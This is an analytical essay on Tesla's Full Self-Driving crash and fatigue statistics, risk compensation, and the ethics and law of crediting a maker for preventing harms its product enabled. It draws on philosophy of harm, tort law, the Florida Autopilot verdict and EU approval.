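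Road type, which Tesla did control for, gives an idea of how much such factors can matter. Drivers did 63% of their FSD miles on highways but only 46% of their manual miles. Across all roads, major collisions are 61% less common on FSD than in manual driving. If FSD had the same mix of roads as manual driving, they would be 48% less common. Nobody knows how adjusting for other factors would change the result. People may well turn FSD off in snow or around roadworks, and any crashes that follow would count against human drivers.

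The file also records 0.117 major collisions per million highway miles for Teslas driven by hand in Europe, 45% fewer than for those driven by hand in North America. This difference between two continents with different roads and drivers is as large as the one Tesla reports between FSD and manual driving, which is another reason for caution. Compared with manual driving in Europe, FSD in North America did no better on highways, 43% better on arterials, 16% better on urban collectors and about the same on local roads.

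The comparison also depends on which crashes count as FSD crashes. Tesla includes a crash if FSD was on at any point in the five seconds before it, which the company says allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Suppose 50 of the 2,430 highway collisions in the manual group happened between five and 30 seconds after FSD went off. Counting them as FSD collisions would shrink the highway gap from 45% to 24%, because the FSD group has only 142 collisions. The 50 is hypothetical, but Tesla could count the actual number. A longer window would also include crashes unrelated to FSD, but a driver who has just woken up or looked up from a phone may need more than five seconds to take over.

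Tesla's only European data on FSD came from test drives by its own trained operators, who covered about a million miles on FSD without a collision. At the crash rate of European customers driving by hand, a million miles on the same roads would produce about one collision, major or minor, so there would be none about a third of the time by chance. The operators also drove almost 2 million miles by hand without a collision.

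### What Tesla counts as fatigue

According to the file, drivers using FSD had a third as many fatigue events as people driving by hand. If FSD leaves drivers that much more alert, the drowsiness message looks far less reckless.

Tesla describes fatigue events only as those "detected by the Driver Monitoring System on highway roads" and gives no threshold, such as how long the driver's eyes must close. In North America in 2025, the system flagged 2,744 events in 2.05 million miles of manual driving (1.34 per thousand miles) and 701 in 1.58 million miles on FSD (0.44 per thousand miles). Those miles are a tiny part of the billions in the collision study, and Tesla does not explain how it chose them.

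The fatigue count may not measure the same thing in both groups. Elsewhere in the file, Tesla says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns". A tired person steering by hand may wander in the lane, but on FSD the car steers, so even a very tired driver wouldn't show that sign. Since the warning is off during self-driving, Tesla must have counted fatigue on FSD another way.

Tesla treats the low rate of fatigue events with FSD as a sign both that drivers are less tired and that its monitoring works, but a camera that missed sleepy drivers would also produce a low rate. The data do give Tesla's reading some support. If many exhausted people were turning to FSD and the camera detected them equally well in both modes, FSD should have had more fatigue events per mile, and it had fewer. Settling the question would require measuring tiredness the same way in both groups, for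 example by having people score video of drivers' faces without knowing whether FSD was on.

If the lower rate of 0.44 fatigue events per thousand miles is typical, drivers had more than half a million fatigue events during the 1.2 billion highway miles on FSD in the collision study.

Tesla's evidence against complacency has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't come from ordinary use. The company recorded where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in its own engineering vehicles in Europe. On FSD, about 92% checked a mirror, a side window or the car's screen at least once, compared with 91% of manual drivers for changes to the left and 81% for changes to the right. Tesla calls this strong evidence against overreliance. It also mentions similar results from people who were not trained safety drivers, but they were on demonstration drives. Complacency develops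 when an owner drives alone in a car that has behaved well for months, and in the IIHS study of Volvo's system, drivers' attention got worse over just four weeks.

FSD made 513 million lane changes for customers in North America in two months. Tesla reports that only 2.5% of them, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver to pay attention. The fatigue, gaze and warning figures all support Tesla's request to let the car start maneuvers such as lane changes even when it has detected an inattentive driver.

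### What a perfect comparison would leave out

Tesla could fix all of this by randomly deciding whether FSD is available on each trip an owner begins, then counting crashes until the car is parked. For the 1,000 tired workers, this experiment would correctly show a 60% lower risk per drive but miss the 40% rise in crashes, because it starts after people have decided to drive.

Better statistical controls don't account for the risk of trips that FSD makes possible, and can hide it. Critics reasonably want Tesla to compare FSD driving at one in the morning with other driving at the same hour. But if some people are on the road then only because they have FSD, the matched comparison includes the protection FSD gives them and omits its role in their being there. In the net-benefit formula, matching makes the measure of counted saves more accurate but still doesn't subtract the harm from enabled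 exposure.

In November 2024, Tesla told the RDW in a letter that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to Miami Herald's *Tesla Says FSD Is Safer, But Its Numbers Tell A Messier Story*. That would be true if each FSD mile were safer than a manually driven mile and replaced one. Tesla's European file gives total miles but not miles per car, so it can't be used to tell how many of the FSD miles would not otherwise have been driven.

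How much the risky driving FSD enables matters depends on how much FSD reduces collisions. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year by hand and has 50 major collisions, which is close to the average rate for Teslas with active safety features. If FSD halves the risk, it prevents 25 collisions. If it also enables 2 million extra miles by tired people, those miles would need 12.5 collisions per million, 25 times the ordinary manual rate, to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. But if the reduction were only 5% after careful controls, FSD would prevent 2.5 collisions. The extra miles would then cancel the benefit at 2.5 times the ordinary rate, which is plausible for exhausted people who may be asleep.

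If a driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) looks away and crashes, the crash is rightly counted as an FSD crash. But if months of using FSD make someone less attentive or less skilled when driving manually, the resulting crashes are counted as manual crashes, which makes manual driving look worse and FSD look better by comparison.

A crash rate also applies only to the kind of supervision drivers were giving when Tesla measured it. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive", but that Tesla would look at the safety statistics first. Those statistics come from drivers whom Tesla requires to watch the road and who get camera-triggered warnings when they don't, so they can't show how often the same cars would crash if drivers were allowed to look at their phones. By May 2026, Tesla still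 had not allowed this.

### Drivers asleep with the system on

Some people have gone further than texting and slept while the system was running. In September 2026, Congressman Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the people in the videos as asleep or otherwise distracted, so some videos may not show anyone asleep. NBC also found 13 citations of drivers in California. Owners have got around the cabin camera with doll heads and photographs of themselves. One man who sleeps while the system is running told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

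*'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that police in Canada caught drivers asleep on FSD throughout 2026. In November, the Ontario Provincial Police stopped a Model Y in Ottawa whose driver had both eyes closed and no hands on the wheel. The charge came to 490 Canadian dollars. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes a 22-year-old from Sacramento who hit a patrol car and told authorities he had fallen asleep in self-driving mode. A driver who has crashed has an obvious reason to mention the software, and only the car's data can confirm that it was on.

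These reports show that people fall asleep while using FSD, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sleepers went unfilmed or how many of the videos are jokes. The number of videos could also rise because more people own Teslas or because the subject has become popular online. Even a reliable count of sleepers would need to be compared with the number of people who fall asleep while driving by hand.

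Relying on videos would badly skew that comparison. Someone who nods off while steering by hand usually wakes up or leaves the lane within seconds, before anybody can film it, while someone who nods off on FSD may travel for miles. FSD lets people sleep long enough to be filmed and also keeps them alive while they sleep, so each genuine video could be counted both as a save and as a danger that FSD made possible. A video can't show what the driver would have done without FSD. The man who talked about the taboo is more informative, since he seems to have started sleeping because the system improved, which is a clear example of risk compensation.

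### The European vote

Driver monitoring has also been an issue in Europe. The RDW approved FSD in April 2026 after 18 months of work. It told Reuters that it runs its own tests and does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics. Its assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how the agency weighed the fatigue and gaze studies. According to Popa, the next five countries to allow FSD accepted the Dutch certificate without doing any tests.

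EU-wide approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. A meeting to consider it has been postponed to December 15, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). On December 1, the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) described a vote on December 15 as only a possibility. On December 4, France's transport minister said his country would vote in favor. A rejection would cancel the national approvals, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

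France had been among the strongest critics. Under pressure from several countries, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring, cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission requires further safety changes before approval.

These changes probably make the system safer, and stricter monitoring should also make it less useful to people who want to sleep while it drives. But the North American collision figures come from a different product from the one Europeans would get. If the EU approves the system, regulators could collect the data missing from Tesla's file, starting with how far each owner drives before and after getting it.

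### Waymo and the missing supervisor

Waymo's taxis have no human driver who could become careless, so the company can compare its cars with human drivers directly. Tesla's figures compare people driving with FSD to people driving without it. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) gives Waymo's latest result, 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

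Waymo's method is also better than Tesla's. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its taxis with human-driven cars in the same cities and adjusts for the roads and neighborhoods they use. It compares crashes of the same type, such as those with an airbag deployment or a serious injury, and publishes in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers. A Waymo taxi also can't hand control to a driver in a difficult moment and have the crash counted as the driver's. The figure is still the company's own, but it is much stronger evidence than Tesla's that the automation itself prevents crashes.

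Waymo's figure is still a rate, however, so like Tesla's it leaves out added trips. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home, and the taxis also drive empty between fares. If half of Waymo's miles were added in these ways, 100 miles of taxi travel would replace 50 miles of human driving, and injury crashes would fall by 64% instead of 82%. Miles would have to increase more than fivefold before the total number of injury crashes rose. The figure also leaves out harm that involves no crash, such as a stopped taxi blocking an ambulance, which the senators want companies to report.

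The figure may understate the benefit for tired people. Waymo's benchmark is ordinary human driving, and someone who takes a robotaxi because they are exhausted would have driven much worse. In the example of the 1,000 workers, if a robotaxi were only 82% safer than an exhausted driver, the crash risk per trip would fall from 1% to 0.18%. If all 1,000 took robotaxis home, including the 800 who would otherwise have stayed off the road, there would be 1.8 crashes on average, slightly fewer than the 2 that happened when only 200 people drove.

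## Credit and blame for undoing a danger one enabled

Even a perfect count of prevented crashes would not settle how much credit the maker deserves for preventing them. If a company tempts an exhausted person to drive and then stops the car in time, many people would say it has done that person no favor.

### The argument against credit

The argument against giving credit has three premises and a conclusion:

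1. The system put the driver in danger.
2. By preventing the crash, it only returned the driver to where they would have been without it.
3. Returning someone to where they would have been does not benefit them.
4. So the maker earns no credit for the rescue.

The argument fits well the case of an arsonist who sets fire to a house and then puts the fire out. The owner is no better off than if the arsonist had stayed at home, and is probably worse off because of the damage. But once the house is burning, it matters a great deal whether the arsonist puts the fire out. "No credit" can therefore only mean no credit for the two acts taken together, because putting out the fire was still the right thing to do.

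Suppose a surgeon nicks an artery while removing a tumor, then repairs it. The surgeon deserves no separate credit for the repair, and a hospital that recorded it as a life saved would be making the same mistake as a carmaker that boasts of saves on trips it enabled. But the surgeon still deserves credit for removing the tumor, because the argument applies only to the repair.

A lifeguard's presence can draw weak swimmers into the water, much as driver assistance can draw tired people onto the road. People still readily credit the lifeguard with a rescue. Some of those swimmers would have gone in anyway, and a lifeguard can save people who are too weak to save themselves. Tesla's FSD is different because it depends on an alert driver, yet Tesla invites tired people to use it.

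If a car detects a drunk driver and pulls over, its maker deserves full credit for removing the danger when the driver would have driven drunk in any car, because the system did not create that danger. If the driver set out because of the system, the argument applies. But few people would set out drunk because they had a car that pulls over, since it won't get them home. A car that keeps going gives them a much stronger reason to do so.

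So the system put only some of the drivers in danger. Of the 4.2 saves counted among the tired workers, it deserves full credit for the 1.2 among people who would have driven anyway. The argument casts doubt only on credit for the other 3.0, which came on trips the system enabled.

The claim that restoring someone does not benefit them is also too simple. If a stranger pushes you into a river and a passerby pulls you out, the passerby has benefited you, even though you are only back where you started. If the stranger pulls you out instead, they earn no credit for it. The argument therefore works only if the same agent is responsible for both the danger and the rescue. It is fair to Tesla as a company, which wrote both the drowsiness message and the braking software, but less fair to an engineer who works only on the brakes.

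### The driver's own choice

A serious objection is that the driver chose to drive. Tesla has argued in court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to Carscoops. Adults know that driving exhausted is dangerous, and the maker tells them in the manual to stay attentive. We don't blame a company that makes good winter tires for everyone who goes out in a snowstorm. If the driver's choice makes the driver solely responsible for the danger, the maker is like the passerby at the river and deserves credit for all 4.2 saves.

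The usual reply is that the maker could foresee the misuse. The driver can be at fault too, since two parties can share the blame for one crash. Tesla's drowsiness message makes the reply unusually strong, because it goes to drivers whom the car has already found to be sleepy, and they are in no state to judge the advice well.

Advertising can also make misuse easier to foresee. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a July 2026 Tesla video in which a 93-year-old woman uses FSD to run errands and visit her family. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer quoted in the article, says people who rely on FSD because of slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems are "a poor backup for the software". Lawyers like White have an interest in lawsuits over FSD, but his point follows from Tesla's own requirement that drivers supervise it. The woman's age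 alone is weak evidence that she can't.

Foreseeing misuse is not enough to make a maker blameworthy for it. Every carmaker can foresee that some customers will drive drunk, and few people blame carmakers for all drunk driving. The case for blame is most convincing when the product makes the misuse more attractive and the maker has also passed up a reasonable safeguard. An ordinary car gives nobody a new reason to drive drunk. Winter tires make driving in a snowstorm more attractive, but it is hard to think of a safeguard the tire company left out. FSD gives tired people a new reason to drive, and if drivers can defeat its camera with sunglasses, a better camera is probably available.

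The driver's choice also does nothing to answer a pedestrian or a person in another car, who did not agree to any of this.

### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Philosophers who think people can share blame for a harm disagree about how much it matters how each person contributed. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh gives the standard contrast between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a boulder onto a victim does harm, while someone who fails to stop a boulder already rolling merely allows it. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

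Removing a barrier is harder to classify. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a firefighter sets up a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy takes it away. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count all such removals as doing harm. Others, following Philippa Foot, count them as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a separate category, enabling harm. In their view, people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

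This sense of enabling is narrower than the one in "enabled exposure", but both may apply to driver assistance. The fear of falling asleep is a barrier that keeps some tired people off the road, and software that steers for them removes that barrier. The comparison is imperfect, because a tired worker still has to decide to drive, while someone falling toward a net has no decision to make. If the comparison holds, Barry and Øverland's view would require more of the maker than of a bystander, but less than of someone who cuts a brake line.

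A maker can also withdraw protection that it has been providing, as Tesla does when FSD shuts off for a driver who ignores its warnings. McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) proposes a test for such cases. Withdrawing protection counts as killing if the protection was already working, complete and able to sustain itself, and as letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from its provider. FSD has to keep steering, so by this test, switching it off while the driver sleeps would be letting the driver die.

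That seems too lenient if the driver is on the road only because of FSD. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with a man on a gallows with a noose around his neck. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor, McMahan's test may classify the hanging as merely allowing a death. Samuel Rickless treats it as doing harm because nothing threatened the man until the lever moved. By the same reasoning, a worker who would otherwise have slept at work was in no danger until FSD made the trip seem manageable, while a worker who would have driven by hand was already in danger. The same shutdown could then be closer to doing harm to the first worker and closer to allowing harm to the second. The software can't distinguish the two drivers, which is a good reason for the car to pull over before it gives up control.

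Jason Hanna's example of a poisoned teapot is closer to the case of rescuing someone from a danger one created. In the morning, someone poisons a pot from which a victim drinks every afternoon, and there is still time to warn the victim. Unruh describes two variations. In the first, the poisoner can either warn the victim or save two drowning strangers, but not both. Intuitively, the poisoner should warn the victim, even though this saves fewer people, so creating a danger seems to bring a special duty to remove it. In the second, two people are going to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by running over a stranger. Running over the stranger is intuitively wrong, so the special duty does not extend to killing someone else.

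For driver assistance, this suggests that a maker who helped put a sleepy driver on the road owes that driver more than it owes a stranger, but that the car still shouldn't swerve into a cyclist to save the driver. The maker's motives don't seem to affect this duty. Unruh finds that our intuitions stay the same if the poisoner was merely careless, or was hiding the poison from somebody worse. Even if Tesla meant its drowsiness message to save lives, it would still have to protect the drivers who followed the advice.

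No account of these cases has won general agreement. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) explain in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* that, according to Hanna, the promising ways of showing that the poisoner's silence is worse than allowing harm seem to make it as bad as doing harm, and vice versa. Unruh prefers to treat it as an unusual case of allowing harm, with a separate argument for why our own past acts matter. She leaves open several variations, including one in which an agent starts a threat while ensuring a later chance to avert it. Selling FSD to tired people in a car with good brakes could fairly be described this way.

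If people have a duty to undo dangers they enabled, the argument against credit is partly right. A poisoner who calls for help in time to save the victim has only done their duty, and the victim owes them no thanks. But the call still matters a great deal, because without it the poisoner would have killed someone.

### Preemption

Most of the argument so far depends on how the driver would have fared without the system. Philosophers use the same comparison in the counterfactual account of harm, which defines an act as harming a person if they would have been better off without it.

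The best-known difficulty for the counterfactual account of harm is preemption, in which one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes an example from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with a better-behaved concept.

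Driver assistance can produce the same puzzle. Suppose FSD steers a worker into a barrier that the worker, driving by hand, would have hit while asleep. On the counterfactual account, the software did no harm, even though it steered the car into the barrier. The same problem arises with rescues. If a driver wakes up and is about to brake for the truck when the car brakes first, the car's braking makes no difference to the driver, though the car's log would probably still show a save.

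A company could cite preemption as an excuse, arguing that a rival would have sold the same people a similar system. An example from Frances Howard-Snyder makes this excuse look weak. An SS officer tortures a prisoner to death, and if he had stayed at home with a sore throat, a colleague would have done the same. She says the colleague's readiness does not lessen the officer's wrongdoing. A rival's readiness to sell a similar system is no better an excuse.

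Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, responds to preemption by comparing an act only with the alternatives relevant in the situation. This approach seems right, but someone has to decide which alternatives are relevant. Two groups of computer scientists have built that decision into formal definitions.

### Harm measured from a default action

In the definition by Richens and colleagues, the harm from an action a with the outcome y is

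h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

where y\* is an outcome the default action might have produced, U is how good an outcome is for the person, and the sum runs over all the values of y\*. In words, it is the person's average loss compared with the default, given what actually happened. Cases in which they would have fared worse under the default count as zero harm, and a matching formula counts them as benefit.

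In this example, a safe night scores 1, a serious crash scores 0, and a worker would certainly have crashed if they had driven home manually.

| Default | If FSD prevents the crash | If FSD crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Same drive by hand | Benefit of 1 | No harm |
| No system, and the worker would have slept at work | No benefit | Harm of 1 |
| No system, and the worker would have driven anyway | Benefit of 1 | No harm |

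People who think the rescue deserves credit are using the first row, and those who think it deserves none are using the second. The last two rows have the same default, so people can agree on it and still disagree about what this worker would have done.

When FSD prevents the crash, the harm is zero in every row, because no alternative would have been better than a safe night. The harm is also zero when an arsonist puts out the fire before it does any damage. We blame both for the risk they created, so the harm that actually occurred can't be the only basis for blame. Richens and colleagues also define expected harm, which an agent can calculate before acting. For a worker who would otherwise have slept safely at work, an assisted drive with a 0.4% chance of a crash has an expected harm of 0.004, however the night turns out.

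They also suggest that an AI system should give harm extra weight by subtracting λ times the harm from the ordinary measure of how good an outcome is. If λ is 1, harm counts double. For the tired workers, with "no system" as the default, the score falls from −0.8 to −2.8, which is the benefit of 1.2 minus twice the harm of 2.0. With "same drive by hand" as the default, there is no harm, so the score stays at 4.2. Giving harm more weight therefore makes the choice of default more important.

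The examples that Richens and colleagues give suggest that people choose as the default whatever the agent was supposed to do. A doctor who withholds a treatment that the guidelines require has harmed the patient, because the default is to give it. For a bystander with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so a bystander who does nothing has not done harm. If Tesla owed a sleepy driver the advice to stop, the default is that the driver stops. If it owed the driver nothing, the default is that the driver keeps driving by hand. We therefore have to decide what the maker owed before we can use the formula to tell whether it did harm.

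### Harm measured from a default level of well-being

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms a person if the person ends up below that level and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

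Their test for causation lets an analyst hold some actual facts fixed while changing others. In Bradley's example, the cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him after all.

In one of their examples, an automated car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, but its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond to an alert. The car steers into a safety fence instead and injures him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the collision would have injured him more severely. Bob replies that he would have swerved safely around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If we add that option to the model and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him.

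Suppose FSD stops for the truck so suddenly that the tired driver breaks a wrist, and suppose the default outcome is an uninjured driver. The braking did harm, but not strict harm, because without it the driver would have hit the truck. But the earlier suggestion to turn on FSD strictly harmed the driver if the alternative was to say "Take a break" and the driver would have obeyed and slept safely.

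The choice of default level can also reverse these results. Beckers and his coauthors discuss a woman, Veronica, who breaks Betty's arm while saving her from drowning. They think it reasonable to take drowning as the default, which means Veronica did no harm. That default seems right if Veronica was a passerby, but it would be far too generous if she had talked Betty into going into the river. A similar default would be far too generous to a maker that talked a driver into the trip.

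Each group has found a weakness in the other's definition. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier, but if the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have shot the soldier instead. The rival definition lets an analyst assume that the second sharpshooter would not have fired even if the officer had tried a rescue, and so conclude that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. That conclusion seems wrong, and the same reasoning would let people blame a carmaker for a crash it could not have prevented.

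Beckers and his coauthors object that, by the definition of Richens and colleagues, an agent who takes the default action never does harm. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them does no harm even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the drug. Richens and colleagues can answer that "no treatment" is the better default for that question. But a company could abuse the definition by making whatever is standard in its industry the default and declaring its own product harmless.

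### Duties and damages in tort law

Courts have long dealt with such cases without a formal definition. In the United States, people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who created the danger does have a duty to act. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, covers this in sections 321 and 322. A person who realizes that their own act has created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to stop it from hurting anyone, even if they could not have known of the risk when they acted. This duty closely resembles the poisoner's duty to warn. A person who fulfills it avoids liability for failing to act, but gets no reward.

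Section 920 allows a kind of credit when the same wrongful conduct both harmed and benefited the victim. The court can subtract the benefit from the damages, as far as that is fair, but only if the benefit went to the same interest that the conduct harmed. A surgeon who operates without consent can argue that the operation spared the patient later pain. But a newspaper that ruins an author's reputation can't reduce the damages for that harm by showing that the scandal increased the author's book sales.

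If the driver with the broken wrist sued over the advice to use FSD, the maker might argue that the braking saved the driver's life. The court would have to decide whether the driver would have been in front of that truck without the advice. If not, there would be no benefit to subtract from the damages. The maker's rescues of other customers would not reduce this driver's damages.

The legal scholar Ariel Porat would go further in the defendant's favor. *Offsetting Risks* (2007) criticizes courts for holding a negligent person liable for the whole of a harm even when the same choice made other harms less likely. Suppose a doctor negligently picks a treatment with an expected harm of $500 over one with an expected harm of $400. The choice adds $100 of expected harm, but the doctor can expect to pay $500. Porat would reduce the damages to reflect the risk that the choice removed. The proposal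 fits well when a driver would have driven tired anyway, because FSD adds a risk of inattention but removes some of the risk of drifting off the road. It does little for a maker whose customer would have been in bed without FSD, because FSD removed no risk that this person would have faced.

### The Florida verdict

Courts in product-liability cases have also had to decide how much a customer's misuse excuses the maker. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in collisions, because collisions are foreseeable even though they are not a car's intended use. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered the case of a driver who had stopped watching the road while using Tesla's Autopilot.

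On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against the company as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot "helped enable driver inattention". McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had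 reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

The jury divided the blame between Tesla and the driver, rejecting Tesla's claim that he alone was responsible, though it evidently thought he was more to blame. The plaintiffs were bystanders, but a driver who sued over his own injuries would have a much harder time. Since 2023, Florida has generally barred people from recovering damages in such cases if they are more than half at fault for their own harm.

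Tesla also objected that the jury had heard about Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the company's arguments and upheld the verdict in February 2026. Electrek (2026) agreed with her because Tesla had used those claims for years to sell the feature. A company whose advertising leads people to pay less attention cannot easily claim that their inattention was unexpected.

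The verdict may not last, because Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups filed a brief the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes the brief as opposing a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. It still listed the appeal as pending in August.

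If the court accepts that argument, industry practice would nearly become the legal default. A maker could then answer many claims by showing that its driver monitoring was no worse than its competitors', even if stricter camera monitoring would have kept the driver awake or stopped them from driving.

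## Net benefit: which gains and whose harms may be set against each other

A jury in a case like the Florida one decides what a company owes particular victims. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system has to consider everyone on the road, including the people who gain from it. The regulator can count only injuries and deaths, which gives a harm total, or also count what people get out of driving more or faster, which gives a welfare total. A system can improve one of these totals while making the other worse.

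### When extra risk is worth it to the driver

In the earlier example of Peltzman's model, a driver responded to a safety device by speeding up, which cut the device's safety benefit from $2.60 to $1.56. But the driver also saved time worth $1.19, so the total gain was $2.75, slightly more than if the driver had not sped up.

Economists often interpret risk compensation as people trading added safety for other benefits. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) explained the lack of a clear safety benefit from airbags and anti-lock brakes by suggesting that drivers "trade off enhanced safety for speedier trips". If so, the equipment saved drivers time, a benefit that crash statistics don't measure.

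The argument also applies to the 1,000 tired workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crash costs $100,000 and the driver bears all of it. A well-informed worker would drive home by hand only if the trip was worth more than $1,000, or 1% of that cost. With assistance, the threshold falls to $400. The 500 people who drive only because of the system must value the trip at $400 to $1,000 each, or at least $200,000 together. The 0.8 extra crashes cost $80,000, so the workers as a group are at least $120,000 better off even though crashes rise by 40%.

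This result depends on the workers knowing the risk. If they think assistance lowers it to 0.1%, they will drive for anything worth more than $100. Suppose the trip is worth $120 to each of the 500. They gain $60,000 from getting home, but the extra crashes still cost $80,000, so the group is $20,000 worse off. Such mistakes are likely. *From theory to practice in road safety policy* (Noland, 2013) describes a theory by the psychologist Fuller in which people don't perceive statistical risks correctly and can't use them in their decisions. Advertising that exaggerates a system's safety makes the mistake bigger.

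The argument also depends on drivers paying for their own crashes. Suppose half the cost falls on other people. A well-informed worker then counts only $200 of the $400 expected cost of an assisted drive. The workers together are at least $60,000 better off, but everyone else is $40,000 worse off. Total welfare still rises, but people who never chose the risk pay for part of the drivers' gain. Economists usually propose a tax or subsidy, and Hoy (2023) considers the possible role of each when buyers choose their own safety features. A tax could discourage the riskier trips, but it wouldn't compensate injured people unless the government passed the money on to them.

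A welfare total that credits drivers with extra trips must also subtract the trips that other people give up. Peltzman reported more pedestrian deaths after the 1960s safety rules, but Noland points out that pedestrians should respond to reckless drivers by being more careful. A parent who stops letting a child walk to school helps keep pedestrian injuries down, but the family loses those walks.

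The common measure of deaths per mile is an awkward compromise between the two totals. Noland explains that people who use it assume mobility is good and treat casualties as an unfortunate result. The measure also gives every mile the same value, whether someone is visiting a hospital or a taxi is driving around empty.

### Older drivers

People giving up driving because of age are among those who stand to gain the most mobility from driver assistance. In March 2026, Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying out a Cybertruck and said FSD "can give you back your freedom". Osmonbekov quotes the 93-year-old in the company's July video: "I don't have to wait for someone". Mobility is a real benefit to such people, so losing it harms them. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the usual technical definition of risk, the probability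 of harm combined with its severity, can cover lost mobility if "harm" is defined broadly enough.

Critics answer that FSD is the wrong way to provide it. Angel Reyes, a personal injury lawyer in Texas, told Osmonbekov that a technology that needs a capable supervisor shouldn't be marketed to people who can't drive safely without it. Brian White, the lawyer quoted earlier, said those who would benefit most are "often the ones least able to supervise".

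Whether this is true depends on why someone finds driving hard. Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes involving right turns. The researchers suggested stiffness or poor eyesight as possible reasons. Cameras that cover the sides of the car could help a person who can't easily turn their head but is otherwise alert. The older group was also more often at fault at traffic signals, perhaps because of poor vision or slow reactions. The critics have a stronger case at signals, because NHTSA is investigating FSD for running red lights, so the software may fail where its supervisor does.

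An evaluation would have to separate older users by what they would do without FSD.

| Without FSD, the person would | Possible gains | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Make the same trips by hand | Fewer crashes, less strain | More crashes if they supervise poorly |
| Drive only short, easy trips | Longer trips, visits to family | Crashes on the added trips |
| Stay at home | Independence, fewer missed appointments | Crashes on every trip they make |
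| Get a lift or take a taxi | Convenience, time saved for relatives | Crashes on the drive, minus those on the ride it replaced |

The harms include injuries to passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. To fill in the table, researchers would need crash rates for older drivers with and without FSD, and a way to learn which trips FSD made possible. FSD adds less mobility where a driverless taxi is available, because the taxi can take an older person to many of the same places without anyone having to supervise the driving.

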